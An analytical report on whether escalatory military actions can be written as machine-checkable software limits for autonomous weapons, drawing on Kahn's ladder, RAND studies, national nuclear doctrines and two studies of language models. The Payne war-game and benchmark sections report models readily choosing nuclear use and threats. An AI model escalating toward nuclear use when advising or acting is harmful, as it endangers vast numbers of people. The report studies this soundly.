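# Can escalatory military actions be defined in machine-checkable terms?

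## What a software limit on escalation has to decide

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one participant regards as significant. Systematic study of it began in the Cold War, when an uncontrolled nuclear exchange could have done enormous damage. Political leaders and officers then judged whether a given act would escalate a war. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little human input, can be ready to strike before any such person has looked at the case. A force that fields them may therefore want a software limit that allows ordinary strikes but refers escalatory ones to a human before they are carried out. The software can apply that limit only if someone has written down how to recognise an escalatory strike.

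### Two definitions

Richard Smoke, an American political scientist, defined escalation in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) as "an action that crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war". A saliency is a line that stands out to the people fighting, such as a border or the first use of a new weapon. In the rest of the definition, which Kirkus Reviews quoted, Smoke adds that the actor cannot foresee the full consequences of his act, in particular how it and the opponent's reply may together lead to further acts that cross further lines.

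*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, gives a plainer definition. A conflict escalates when it grows fiercer or wider and crosses "threshold(s) considered significant by one or more of the participants". A threshold is a line between kinds of action, and participants treat crossing it as a change in the conflict. More violence of the same kind counts only if at least one party believes that the conflict has changed in quality. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army, reuses this definition and specifies that "believes" means "perceives".

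Both definitions depend on what the participants regard as significant. They seem to differ on how many participants it takes. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes Smoke's limits as discrete, objective boundaries that both sides understand and respect. For Morgan's team one side's belief is enough, and thresholds exist in the minds of the actors. This matters to a programmer. If both sides recognise a line, somebody can probably write it down; if one side's belief suffices, the line may be invisible to everyone on the programmer's side. (Theorists dispute whether escalation lies in the act or in the adversary's reading of it.)

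Software also cannot evaluate the 2008 definition before a strike, because the belief that makes an act escalatory forms in response to the act. It can evaluate only a substitute, a set of features that tend to accompany such a belief, so the practical question is how good a substitute anyone can write.

### Kinds of escalation

Vertical escalation is an increase in intensity through new types of weapon or new categories of target, as when Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War. Horizontal escalation widens the area of the conflict, as when US forces moved into Cambodia during the Vietnam War. According to a footnote in the RAND study, North Vietnamese forces had made extensive use of Laotian and Cambodian territory before the major American operations there, yet it was the American operations that observers, including Americans, widely perceived as significant escalation. A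 check for border crossings would have given the same result for both armies.

Morgan and his colleagues add a third dimension, political escalation, for changes such as more extreme war aims or looser restraints on harming civilians. They also warn that the labels overlap. The Doolittle Raid of 1942, in which American bombers struck Japan's previously untouched capital, could reasonably count as vertical, horizontal or both. Some escalation has no identifiable step. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping was nearly insignificant at first and eventually destroyed the Japanese economy, but no single action along the way changed the terms of the war.

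A separate classification concerns how escalation comes about:

- *Deliberate escalation* is a choice. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War in the hope of strangling the British war economy, and accepted the risk of drawing in neutral states.
- *Inadvertent escalation* is a deliberate action that its author did not think escalatory but the adversary did. In late 1950 United Nations forces pushed into North Korea, and China, which found the advance intolerable, entered the war.
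- *Accidental escalation* follows from something nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

A software limit is most useful against inadvertent escalation, where an operator would have stopped had he known that the adversary would see the action as crossing a line. Against deliberate escalation, it can only ensure that a human makes the decision, and that person may well approve the action. It would have done little about the bombers of August 1940, because the crews hit a target other than the planned one, and a check on the plan would not have caught that.

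Unfortunately, that is also the case in which the limit is hardest to write, because its author has to list lines that his own side tends not to see. For example, historians long assumed that China intervened in the Korean War because of the approach to the Yalu, the river on its border. Later work on Chinese records, cited by Morgan's team, suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas. If so, a buffer zone drawn along the Yalu in 1950 would have stopped the advance long after it crossed that threshold.

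### Why the limit has to exist beforehand

A pilot who is unsure whether a target is politically sensitive can sometimes call headquarters, but only if events move slowly enough. The RAND study accepts the common view that people escalate and weapons do not, but points out that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an armed system patrolling a border that misinterprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire. A human sentry might make the same mistake, but if the machine fires within a second or so, nobody else has a chance to correct it.

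The alternative is to make the judgement in advance and write it into the software. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons programmed to engage any foreign vessel or aircraft that comes within a set distance. Sacks argues that the blockade is most stable when the weapons reliably do what their designers intended and the approaching side knows that they will. If either condition fails, at least one side can't be sure what the weapons will do. A limit on escalation has the same structure, except that the instruction is to stop instead of to fire. In both cases, whoever wrote the code chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier and with a different crisis in mind.

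Such a limit is often a cap above which the system must hold its action and refer it to a human. Holding gives people time to think, but it is a military disadvantage if the target moves. The system holds only the strikes that the software has flagged, and everything else goes ahead at machine speed.

*Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) sets out a guide for writing the decision rules by which simulated American and Soviet leaders would escalate or hold back in automated war games. Davis and Stan expected the rules to take many months to write and to apply directly to only a limited range of scenarios. They insisted that the rules reflect the qualitative context, including recent history and events elsewhere in the world, and said the product would not be an "answer machine". They also planned alternative sets of rules, because experts disagreed about how each side would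 behave. That is sensible in a simulation, where an analyst can run the war again with a different set, but a force in the field has to choose one.

### Three questions for any definition

A software limit is built from tests (predicates, in logic), which are yes-or-no questions about a proposed action that software answers from data it holds. A definition is machine-checkable if software can apply it using data available before the action and independent implementations give the same answer. "Is the aim point north of this line?" meets that standard, but "Is this strike provocative?" does not, at least until someone specifies what makes a strike provocative.

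The framework of Mazarr and colleagues, which lists 15 factors for judging the escalatory risk of a policy option, shows how far ordinary expert guidance is from a machine-checkable test. One factor is whether the option threatens highly sensitive targets such as command and control. A programmer could turn that into a list of sites, with some loss of meaning. Another factor is whether the option could lead to inadvertent escalation. That is a reasonable question for a staff officer, but it is circular as a software test, because assessing the risk of escalation is what the test is supposed to do. Mazarr and colleagues offer the framework as an aid to policymakers, not as a source of predictions, so this is not a criticism of it.

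**Do independent readers agree on the answer?** Researchers who sort events into categories call this coder agreement and measure it by how often independent readers put the same event in the same category. Even allies can disagree. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it considered their deployment highly escalatory. According to the RAND study, this baffled American commanders, who saw little political difference between dropping 2,000-pound bombs from an F-117 and dropping the same bombs from an F-16.

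Software can hide this kind of disagreement. Once a programmer has coded the Italian or the American reading, the machine returns the same answer every time, and the consistency looks like precision. So agreement should be measured among people, before anyone writes the code.

**Does the test match what the adversary treats as escalation?** A test can be over-inclusive, catching actions that the limit was not meant to stop, or under-inclusive, missing actions that it was. A force can easily make either error if it assumes that the adversary shares its categories. Davis and Stan concluded, for instance, that Soviet planners appeared to treat using chemical weapons as closer to a tactical choice, and not as escalatory in the way that using nuclear weapons was.

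Iran's shooting down of an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019 illustrates the same error in the opposite direction. According to an essay in The Forge, which relies on an outside research group for the Iranian reasoning, Iran's decision-makers calculated that destroying an uncrewed aircraft would not change the situation much. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, cancelled it less than an hour before execution, and turned to cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. An Iranian software test that permitted attacks on uncrewed aircraft would have failed to flag this one as escalatory. The test would still have had some basis, since the essay also reports war games by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew less aggressive retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Whether an aircraft has a crew helps predict the likely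 reaction, but only weakly in any particular case.

Morgan and his colleagues observe that beliefs about whether an act is escalatory may not form until the act occurs. They add that American analysts could not predict with certainty how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of its satellites. Better intelligence about an adversary does not help when the adversary has not yet decided how it would react.

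The third question is by far the hardest, and a rule's success on the first two is no evidence that it will succeed on the third. For example, a ban on strikes on Tuesdays is machine-checkable and every reader will agree on what it covers, but it is worthless as a limit on escalation.

### An example policy

Consider an invented policy for a drone force. The software holds a strike and refers it to a human if the strike

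1. lands across an international border;
2. hits a class of target that the force has not yet struck in the conflict;
3. falls within 50 km of a listed nuclear site; or
4. takes the escalation score above 10 points in 24 hours.

An escalation score is a number that measures how escalatory an action or series of actions is. The window is the period over which past actions count towards the cap, here 24 hours. Any strike that triggers none of the four clauses goes ahead.

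Clause 1 addresses horizontal escalation and clause 2 vertical escalation. Clause 3 addresses the risk that an adversary could mistake a conventional raid near its nuclear forces for the start of an attack on them. Clause 4 covers campaigns like the one against Japanese shipping, in which no single action stands out. No clause covers political escalation, because a drone force has no data on what its government has just demanded in negotiations. All four clauses are rules, whose content is fixed before the event, rather than standards such as "no disproportionate response", whose content is decided only when someone applies them.

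The policy seems to do well on the first question. It needs target coordinates, a map, a log of earlier strikes sorted by class, a list of nuclear sites, a table of points and a clock, and the force can have all of these before it acts. But people have to draw up the map, the classes, the list and the table, and readers may disagree about them. Clause 4 has a further difficulty, since escalatory risk "cannot be reduced to a single number", according to Mazarr and colleagues.

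The Bosnian campaign of 1995 is a rough test of the third question. Late in the campaign, NATO planners chose, purely for operational reasons, to attack an air-defence target in western Bosnia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the alliance had not yet used in the conflict. The RAND team reports that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders interpreted the missiles as a major escalation. The example policy would probably have allowed the strike, because NATO was already bombing the country and had already attacked the same class of target further east, and no nuclear site was involved. Only the score could have stopped it, and only if whoever wrote the points table had thought to assign many points to a new type of weapon.

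A fifth clause, on weapons not yet used in the conflict, would have caught the Tomahawks. It would also have held the first use of every other new munition, including those the Serbs would not have noticed. It would still have missed the spread of NATO's attacks on air defences from eastern to western Bosnia, which the Serbs also took as a deliberate and significant escalation, but which NATO carried out as a matter of course once it had enough aircraft.

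## Herman Kahn's ladder of 44 steps

A longer list might fill the gaps in a four-clause policy. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, wrote the best-known one in *On Escalation* (1965). He pictured a conflict as a ladder on which each rung stands for a more dangerous act or situation than the rung below. The ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. The top rung is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal to do as much damage as it can.

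The thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups, which Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces with Kahn's descriptions:

- *Rungs 1–3, subcrisis manoeuvring:* diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations.
- *Rungs 4–9, traditional crises:* shows of force, mobilisation and harassment.
- *Rungs 10–20, intense crises:* many people start to believe that nuclear war could really happen.
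- *Rungs 21–25, bizarre crises:* very limited use of nuclear weapons.
- *Rungs 26–31, exemplary central attacks:* limited attacks on the opponent's homeland.
- *Rungs 32–38, military central wars:* all-out war in which the attacker tries to limit harm to civilians.
- *Rungs 39–44, civilian central wars:* war in which cities are targets too.

Kahn made only modest claims for the ladder. He called it a "scenario generator", a device for imagining how a Cold War incident might lead to some aftermath. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes another of his descriptions, "a generalized (or abstract) scenario". His second metaphor was an elevator in a department store with seven floors, each offering leaders options of varying intensity. In that picture, a crisis can reach rung 15 without passing through rung 14. A programmer who turned the rungs into tests would expect more of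 them than Kahn did.

### Ten rungs as tests

Some rungs describe a physical event that sensors or public records could confirm. Others depend on attribution (knowing who did something) or on judging intent or mood. The table sorts ten rungs from across the ladder.

| Rung | Kahn's description, in brief | What a program would need | Machine-checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ostensible crisis | Crisis language with some pretence | A judgement of sincerity | No |
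| 5. Show of force | Acts that hint that violence is "thinkable" | A judgement of intent | No |
| 8. Harassing acts of violence | Attacks, often clandestine or unattributed | Attribution | No |
| 10. Provocative breaking-off of diplomatic relations | A dramatic break that points towards war | A public event and a judgement of mood | No |
| 12. Large conventional war | Heavy fighting without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | A count of troops or casualties | Yes, once someone sets the number |
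| 15. Barely nuclear war | Nuclear use that is accidental, or that its author passes off as accidental | A physical event and a judgement of intent | No |
| 17. Limited evacuation | A government moves about 20% of people | A count | Yes |
| 21. Local nuclear war, exemplary | Nuclear use to warn or bargain | A physical event and a judgement of purpose | No |
| 26. Demonstration attack on the homeland | A visible but harmless explosion, perhaps in a desert | Location and damage | Yes |
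| 41. Augmented disarming attack | An attack on weapons, altered to do extra damage to civilian targets | A judgement of intent | No |

Three of the ten rungs pass. A different selection would change the fraction a little (a formal declaration of war, rung 32, would also pass). The failures come from how Kahn distinguished the rungs rather than from careless drafting. He often used purpose to separate rungs that would otherwise be identical. On rung 21 a country uses a nuclear weapon in a local war to send a warning, and on rung 23 it does so for ordinary military reasons, though the weapon, the target and the damage could be the same.

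Software could check a strike's purpose if the force recorded it in the mission order, but the adversary can't read that order, so the check would be a poor guide to whether the adversary will regard the strike as escalation. Attribution has the same problem, since a force always knows when it has carried out an unattributed attack, but what matters is whether the victim works it out.

Many rungs are also states of a conflict rather than acts. A large conventional war, for example, might include several thousand strikes, but no single strike is such a war. Nearly everything a conventionally armed drone force does would fall between rungs 8 and 13, so Kahn's list has little detail in the range such a force needs.

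Kahn acknowledged that a rung's position depends on circumstances. He wrote that breaking off diplomatic relations could persuade people that war was near, or could look like a frivolous gesture. He put exemplary attacks on population at rung 29 because he assumed the nuclear balance might become very stable, but thought they would probably belong much higher in a mid-1960s crisis. His rung 13, "large compound escalation", is especially hard for software to detect. A country retaliates in a different theatre, so each act stays fairly low on the ladder while the overall level rises, and a program that checks one strike at a time would miss the escalation.

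### The nuclear firebreak

A firebreak is a threshold that most participants recognise as different in kind, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, which is the standard example. Kahn expected the first unmistakably deliberate use of nuclear weapons since the Second World War to have profound consequences, however limited it was. The nuclear threshold is the best candidate on the ladder for a machine-checkable line, because a weapon either has a nuclear warhead or doesn't, and the force that fires it knows which.

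Kahn set the nuclear threshold somewhat higher than a warhead check would. He put "Barely nuclear war" at rung 15, six rungs below the start of the group that he subtitled "Nuclear Weapons Are Used", because the participants would presumably accept such an episode as an accident or as something limited. He also allowed for a nuclear show of force below the threshold. So his threshold was extensive or openly deliberate use, and a program could recognise that only if it knew how both sides interpreted the explosion. The warhead check is stricter and surely better for a software limit, because Kahn's threshold could let a nuclear strike through on the ground that the enemy might take it for a mistake.

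A warhead check never triggers in a force that has no nuclear weapons. Such a force still needs to identify conventional strikes that might lead a nuclear-armed adversary to cross the firebreak, and it can't do that from its own munitions data.

### Objections to the ladder

A ladder ranks every act on a single scale, although some acts differ in kind rather than degree. The United States responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by increasing its military aid and promising not to send troops. In their prize-winning student essay *Reconstructing the Ladder* (2022), Lo, Ng and Lo ask how a ladder should represent that response.

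Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats rank above or below conventional fighting. Kahn put nuclear ultimatums (rung 16) above a large conventional war (rung 12). The Militarized Interstate Dispute dataset, in which political scientists grade historical disputes by hostility, has the opposite order. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that it grades a threat to use chemical, biological or radiological weapons at level 2, a nuclear alert at level 3 and a conventional attack at level 4. Neither order is obviously wrong, because an ultimatum kills nobody but may make a catastrophe much more likely.

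Lo and colleagues still defend a single scale, because governments don't treat their disputes separately. When the United States tried in 2021 to cooperate with China on climate while competing with it elsewhere, Chinese officials answered that climate cooperation depended on the relationship as a whole. I think an analyst should consider the whole relationship, but that doesn't settle whether an ultimatum ranks above an air raid, and software that compares acts by a single number has to rank them.

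The two sides may also have different ladders. Kahn's has no border skirmish, because the United States and the Soviet Union had no long, hard-to-police border between them. According to Lo and colleagues, China and India both see building supply infrastructure and acclimatising troops to altitude as escalatory in the Himalayas, where logistics are decisive. Tests based on Kahn's list would miss both actions.

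Rivals also add rungs to gain an advantage. India developed Cold Start, a doctrine of small, punitive ground strikes into Pakistan meant to stay below the level that would justify nuclear retaliation. Pakistan responded with short-range nuclear missiles such as the Nasr, which many observers saw as an attempt to put a nuclear rung lower on the ladder. Kahn's ladder is useful but does not easily fit this rivalry, according to an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

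The usual reply is to draw a separate ladder for each pair of rivals. Lo and colleagues suggest that geography, capabilities, public rhetoric and patterns of behaviour create and remove the rungs. For example, China largely kept its air force out of its wars and border conflicts with India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, so using aircraft became a recognisable further step. The reply is sound, but it means more work for a programmer, who would need a table for each adversary and would have to revise it whenever one of them tested a new missile. Past behaviour can also mislead. Lo and colleagues note that China may have held its aircraft back partly to hide how weak its air force was, in which case using them might have stopped being a distinct step once the air force improved.

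Conflicts can also skip rungs. Rebecca Hersman argued in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that intrusive digital technology, dual-use military capabilities and a wider spread of global power challenge traditional ideas about escalation. The CSIS summary describes her "wormholes" as openings through which states could suddenly and inadvertently pass between sub-conventional and strategic conflict.

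Kahn allowed for something similar when he wrote of low-level crises "erupting" into all-out war. Skipped rungs are not in themselves a problem for software, because a test for nuclear use gives the same answer whatever came before. Hersman's argument raises a more serious problem, which is that the leap may start from an act that looks minor. A limit that covers only acts on the high rungs would allow that act.

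### Payne's ladder in code

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) implemented a version of the ladder in software. The large language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The program then revealed both actions at once.

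The models chose from 30 options, each with a numerical value. Complete surrender is worth -95 and a return to pre-crisis positions 0. Formal protests are worth 3, all-out conventional war 100, and an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" 125. The first actual use of a nuclear weapon is worth 450, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centres 1000. The models saw only the verbal descriptions, because Payne wanted to prevent them from optimising the numbers. The program compared the values, and the side with the higher one gained territory in proportion to the gap. Payne's scoring decisions, such as rating a statement about nuclear weapons above all-out conventional war, therefore affected who won.

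This shows that a programmer can code the values of a ladder, which is easier than getting software to recognise the actions on it. The simulation did not have to recognise actions, because the players picked each one by name from a menu. The data on a real strike would be coordinates, a munition and a time, and software would need tests to decide which of the 30 descriptions fits.

Even with the labels supplied, Payne needed an exception, called the gating rule. A "strategic nuclear threat", which targets major cities, is worth 850, and a "final nuclear warning" is worth 950, but both count as only 350 in the territory calculation unless either side has used a nuclear weapon earlier in the game or in the current turn. The rule is meant to preserve the firebreak by preventing a state from winning much territory with the gravest threats before anyone has used a nuclear weapon.

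The rule is sensible, but it gives the same act two values, and the player can't always know which will apply. Both sides move at once, so if the opponent uses a nuclear weapon on the same turn, a threat that would have counted as 350 counts as 850. A cap on that value would fail the requirement that software decide from data available before the action.

The values also mix threats with actions. Payne labels everything from 450 upwards "tactical use" and reports that 95% of games reached that range. But the range also includes the threats at 850 and 950, so the figure may overstate how often anyone used a weapon. In one game, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat partly as "staying below actual nuclear use", although the scale places that threat 400 points above the start of "tactical use".

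According to Payne, all three models treated the step to nuclear use as different in kind, yet they took it readily. He concludes that they placed the critical firebreak between tactical nuclear use and total nuclear war, much higher than human strategists traditionally have. Only Gemini deliberately chose the top option, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

#### Forecasts, accidents and memory

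Claude's forecasts of its opponents' next actions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the steps are so uneven. Among the conventional options, 85 points is nearly the distance from a formal protest to strikes deep inside the opponent's territory. Above 450, most single steps are larger than that. Payne also counts a forecast as exact if it falls within 50 points, so predicting a protest (3) counts as exact when the opponent chooses border incursions (50).

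Large forecasting errors matter more for a limit on escalation. For each model, between 6% and 11% of forecasts were at least 200 points below the action the opponent then took. The players had the same menu of actions as their opponents and a record of past moves, which is far more information than a force can expect in a real crisis.

Payne also built in accidents. When a player chose an action worth 125 or more, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would raise it by one to three rungs. Only the player concerned learned that this was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and they account for both occasions on which GPT-5.2 reached 1000. It had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, where it described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". A cap at 900 would have held the first and approved the second, which then became a full strategic attack. (Several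 of the paper's footnotes nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen 1000, so one document classifies the same events in two ways.)

Each player saw the opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns. If an opponent took nuclear-level action far beyond what it had announced, the record stayed for longer and lost about 15% of its weight per turn. The window Payne set therefore partly determined whether a move looked like a break with the pattern.

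Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings and that the scenarios are a small sample. He also expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested. The deadlines that seemed to turn GPT-5.2 from passive to aggressive were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The study also had no human players for comparison. For this report's question, the ladder's design is better evidence than the models' behaviour on it, because the gating rule would be just as awkward with human players.

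### Five categories instead of 44

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026, has a much shorter scale. In its 76 escalation scenarios, a language model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or use of nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues drew on both Kahn and the dispute data and compressed the 44 rungs to five for feasibility.

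Jensen and colleagues also chose not to rank all five options in a single order. They grouped the options into three tiers (none, conventional and nuclear), ranked by how prominent nuclear weapons are. Within a tier, an attack ranks above a threat. But they do not claim that a conventional attack is less escalatory than a nuclear threat, the comparison on which Kahn and the dispute data disagree. Their main measure needs only the split between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

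The benchmark separates nuclear threats from nuclear use, which makes its results easier to interpret than Payne's band from 450 upwards. Each of the eight models chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation responses and nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. These results may differ from those of Payne's games partly because of the models and the format, since the benchmark consists of single multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no deadline. Over five identical runs, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These percentages measure how consistently models choose and don't show how reliably anyone can classify an act.

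Jensen and colleagues ran one small check that bears on classification. They reran some prompts from all parts of the benchmark with a "None of the above" option, and the models proposed 40 courses of action of their own. The two experts who had written the scenarios then independently matched each proposal to the closest listed option. In 28 cases at least one of them picked the option the model had usually chosen before, and in 20 cases both did. The experts therefore disagreed in at least eight of the 40 cases, even though they had trained together and had at most five options to choose from. Many of the proposals combined options or attached conditions, as real policies tend to.

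A short scale also groups together acts that a limit on escalation would need to separate. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, an adversary has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. On the five-category scale, those strikes fall in the same category as an exchange of artillery fire at a border post, the use of conventional force.

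## Thresholds that governments have declared or agreed

Kahn and his successors had to guess which thresholds states would treat as significant. Some governments have published their own, which should be better evidence than those guesses. Russia and Pakistan have each declared what might lead them to use nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on things that armed forces would not do, and Israel and Lebanon did the same in 1996. The two agreements are much easier to turn into software than the two declarations, and drafting skill explains little of the difference.

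### Russia's nuclear doctrine

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the official English text of the doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024. It lists five conditions that "enable the possibility of nuclear weapons employment". A force fighting Russia might want its software to check whether a planned strike could meet one of them.

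- *Ballistic missiles.* Russia receives reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles against its territory or an ally's. The attacker knows what it is launching and where, so software could check this easily.
- *Weapons of mass destruction.* An adversary uses them against Russian or allied territory, or against Russian forces and facilities abroad. Again the attacker knows its own warheads, though it also needs to know where those forces are.
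- *Nuclear infrastructure.* An adversary's actions affect critical sites "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The attacker would need to know how Russia's nuclear forces depend on each site, and Russia keeps much of that secret. (Ukrainian strikes on bombers and early-warning radars raise this problem, which belongs with the tests for closeness to nuclear forces.)
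- *Conventional aggression.* An attack on Russia or Belarus creates a "critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity". No sensor measures this.
- *Mass air attack.* Russia receives reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", including aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, and on their crossing of its border. Software can count aircraft and compare coordinates with a map, but the doctrine gives no number for "massive". Russia also claims parts of Ukraine as its own territory, so the two sides would load different maps.

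The conditions on ballistic missiles and mass air attack also depend on Russian sensor readings. A false alarm could meet these conditions, and an attacker's software has no data on Russian false alarms.

Even the easy condition is a poor predictor of what Russia will do. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Putin signed the doctrine as Ukraine was striking the Bryansk region with ATACMS, longer-range American missiles. ATACMS are ballistic, so the strike met the wording of the condition almost as soon as the condition existed. Ukrainian troops also held several hundred square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region at the time, which makes it hard to argue that Russia's territorial integrity was intact. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in response to the strike or the occupation.

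An analyst also cannot work out the missing numbers from Russia's behaviour. In March 2025 the Russian defence ministry reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night. The lack of a nuclear response does not show that "massive" means more than 337, because the conditions only make nuclear use possible, and the president decides. Russia may have considered the condition met and chosen not to use nuclear weapons, or it may never have meant the condition to cover slow propeller drones.

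The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that the previous version, from 2020, allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". Putin announced the looser wording in September 2024, after a yearlong analysis by a group from several ministries, according to *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024). *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, treats the change as an attempt to intimidate NATO. It accepts that Russia lowered its declared threshold but denies that nuclear use in the current war became more likely. If that is right, a program that followed the text would have become stricter although the danger had not changed.

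Russia's doctrine lists uncertainty about the "scale, time, and place" of a possible nuclear response among its principles. That alone would not rule out a machine-checkable definition, which has to specify only what would provoke a response, and a government can be clear about that without saying how it would respond. For conventional attacks, however, Russia is vague about both the provocation and the response.

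### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan's best-known thresholds come from an interview. General Khalid Kidwai directed the Strategic Plans Division, which acts as secretariat to the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini, 2002), two Italian physicists report what he told them. Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state were at stake, which he spelled out as four cases:

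1. India conquers "a large part of its territory".
2. India destroys "a large part either of its land or air forces".
3. India proceeds to "the economic strangling of Pakistan".
4. India pushes Pakistan into political destabilisation or creates large-scale internal subversion.

The physicists say their quotations give the precise meaning of what people said, but not always the exact words, so a programmer who parses "a large part" may be parsing a paraphrase.

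If someone supplied the fractions, software could check the territory and force thresholds by comparing the area that India holds, or an estimate of Pakistani losses, with a fixed share of the total. Kidwai supplied no fractions, so Indian planners had to find their own. Cold Start, the Indian doctrine of limited ground strikes, provides for up to eight armoured brigades to advance up to 50 km into Pakistan without crossing the nuclear thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Software could check a 50 km limit, but the figure is India's, not Pakistan's, and the importance of the land within that distance varies along the border. A 50 km stretch of desert might hold very little, but Lahore, one of Pakistan's largest cities, lies well within 50 km of the border.

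Economic strangling is easier to check in some cases than in others. The report's examples are a naval blockade and stopping the waters of the Indus. A naval drone's mission order could show that it is enforcing a blockade, but a program would struggle to determine when lesser interference with shipping becomes strangulation. The domestic threshold is harder to check, because a test would have to establish that India caused unrest in Pakistan.

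Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini asked Kidwai whether the conditions were too broad and vague. He replied that there was no risk of nuclear conflict as long as both sides made decisions rationally. When they asked about a ladder of escalation, he said that Pakistan had options, but that both countries would avoid getting close to the nuclear threshold. The physicists found this "far from reassuring" and compared the policy to a local doomsday machine. The policy does make sense as deterrence, because Kidwai wanted India to stay far from the threshold, and an Indian commander who knew exactly where it was would have less reason to do so.

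### Why governments keep thresholds vague

An exact line licenses everything below it. If Kidwai had said 10% of Pakistan's territory, an Indian planner could have prepared to take 9%.

Dan Altman, an American political scientist, has studied how states exploit such lines. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state imposes without permission, hoping that the adversary will give way rather than escalate. Altman compares it to a thief who grabs a wallet without shooting or threatening the victim, betting that the victim won't fight to get it back. His main modern example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

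Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat led a state to cede territory. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018), which quotes these figures, calls them slightly misleading. One reason for caution is that the smaller number omits any territory ceded after a private threat. The gap is large enough that land grabs by fait accompli would probably still outnumber successful threats if private ones were included.

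Altman's doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a geographical gray area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' core territories or a stretch of ambiguous border. Such places made it easier to gain territory without provoking war, according to the thesis. In its case studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, both sides looked for weaknesses in the other's red lines and took as much as they could without openly firing. Altman's 2018 count includes 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only one, the Argentine seizure of the Falklands, provoked a war.

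These results weaken the standard case for vagueness. A government may keep a threshold vague to avoid implying that it permits everything below it, but adversaries have often treated the vagueness as an opportunity. Altman says that a clear declaration is "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, a small force placed so that an adversary can't take the territory without attacking it. A tripwire also suits software, because "Does this strike hit allied troops?" is much easier to check than "Does this strike threaten territorial integrity?", provided that the attacking force knows where the troops are.

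Staying below a line is not reliably safe either. Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Small seizures of territory have become the main form of conquest, and miscalculated ones have started many of the wars since 1945. States can also make a series of small seizures. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as a series of limited faits accomplis that together bring large gains without provoking major retaliation. As with Kahn's compound escalation, software that checked each action separately might approve all of them.

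The problem remains wherever the line is drawn. Altman and Miller note that a state trying to stop another from acquiring nuclear weapons could draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and they ask what a proliferator could exploit in each case. A test explosion is the easiest of these to recognise, but a line drawn there allows a state to build a bomb as long as it doesn't test it.

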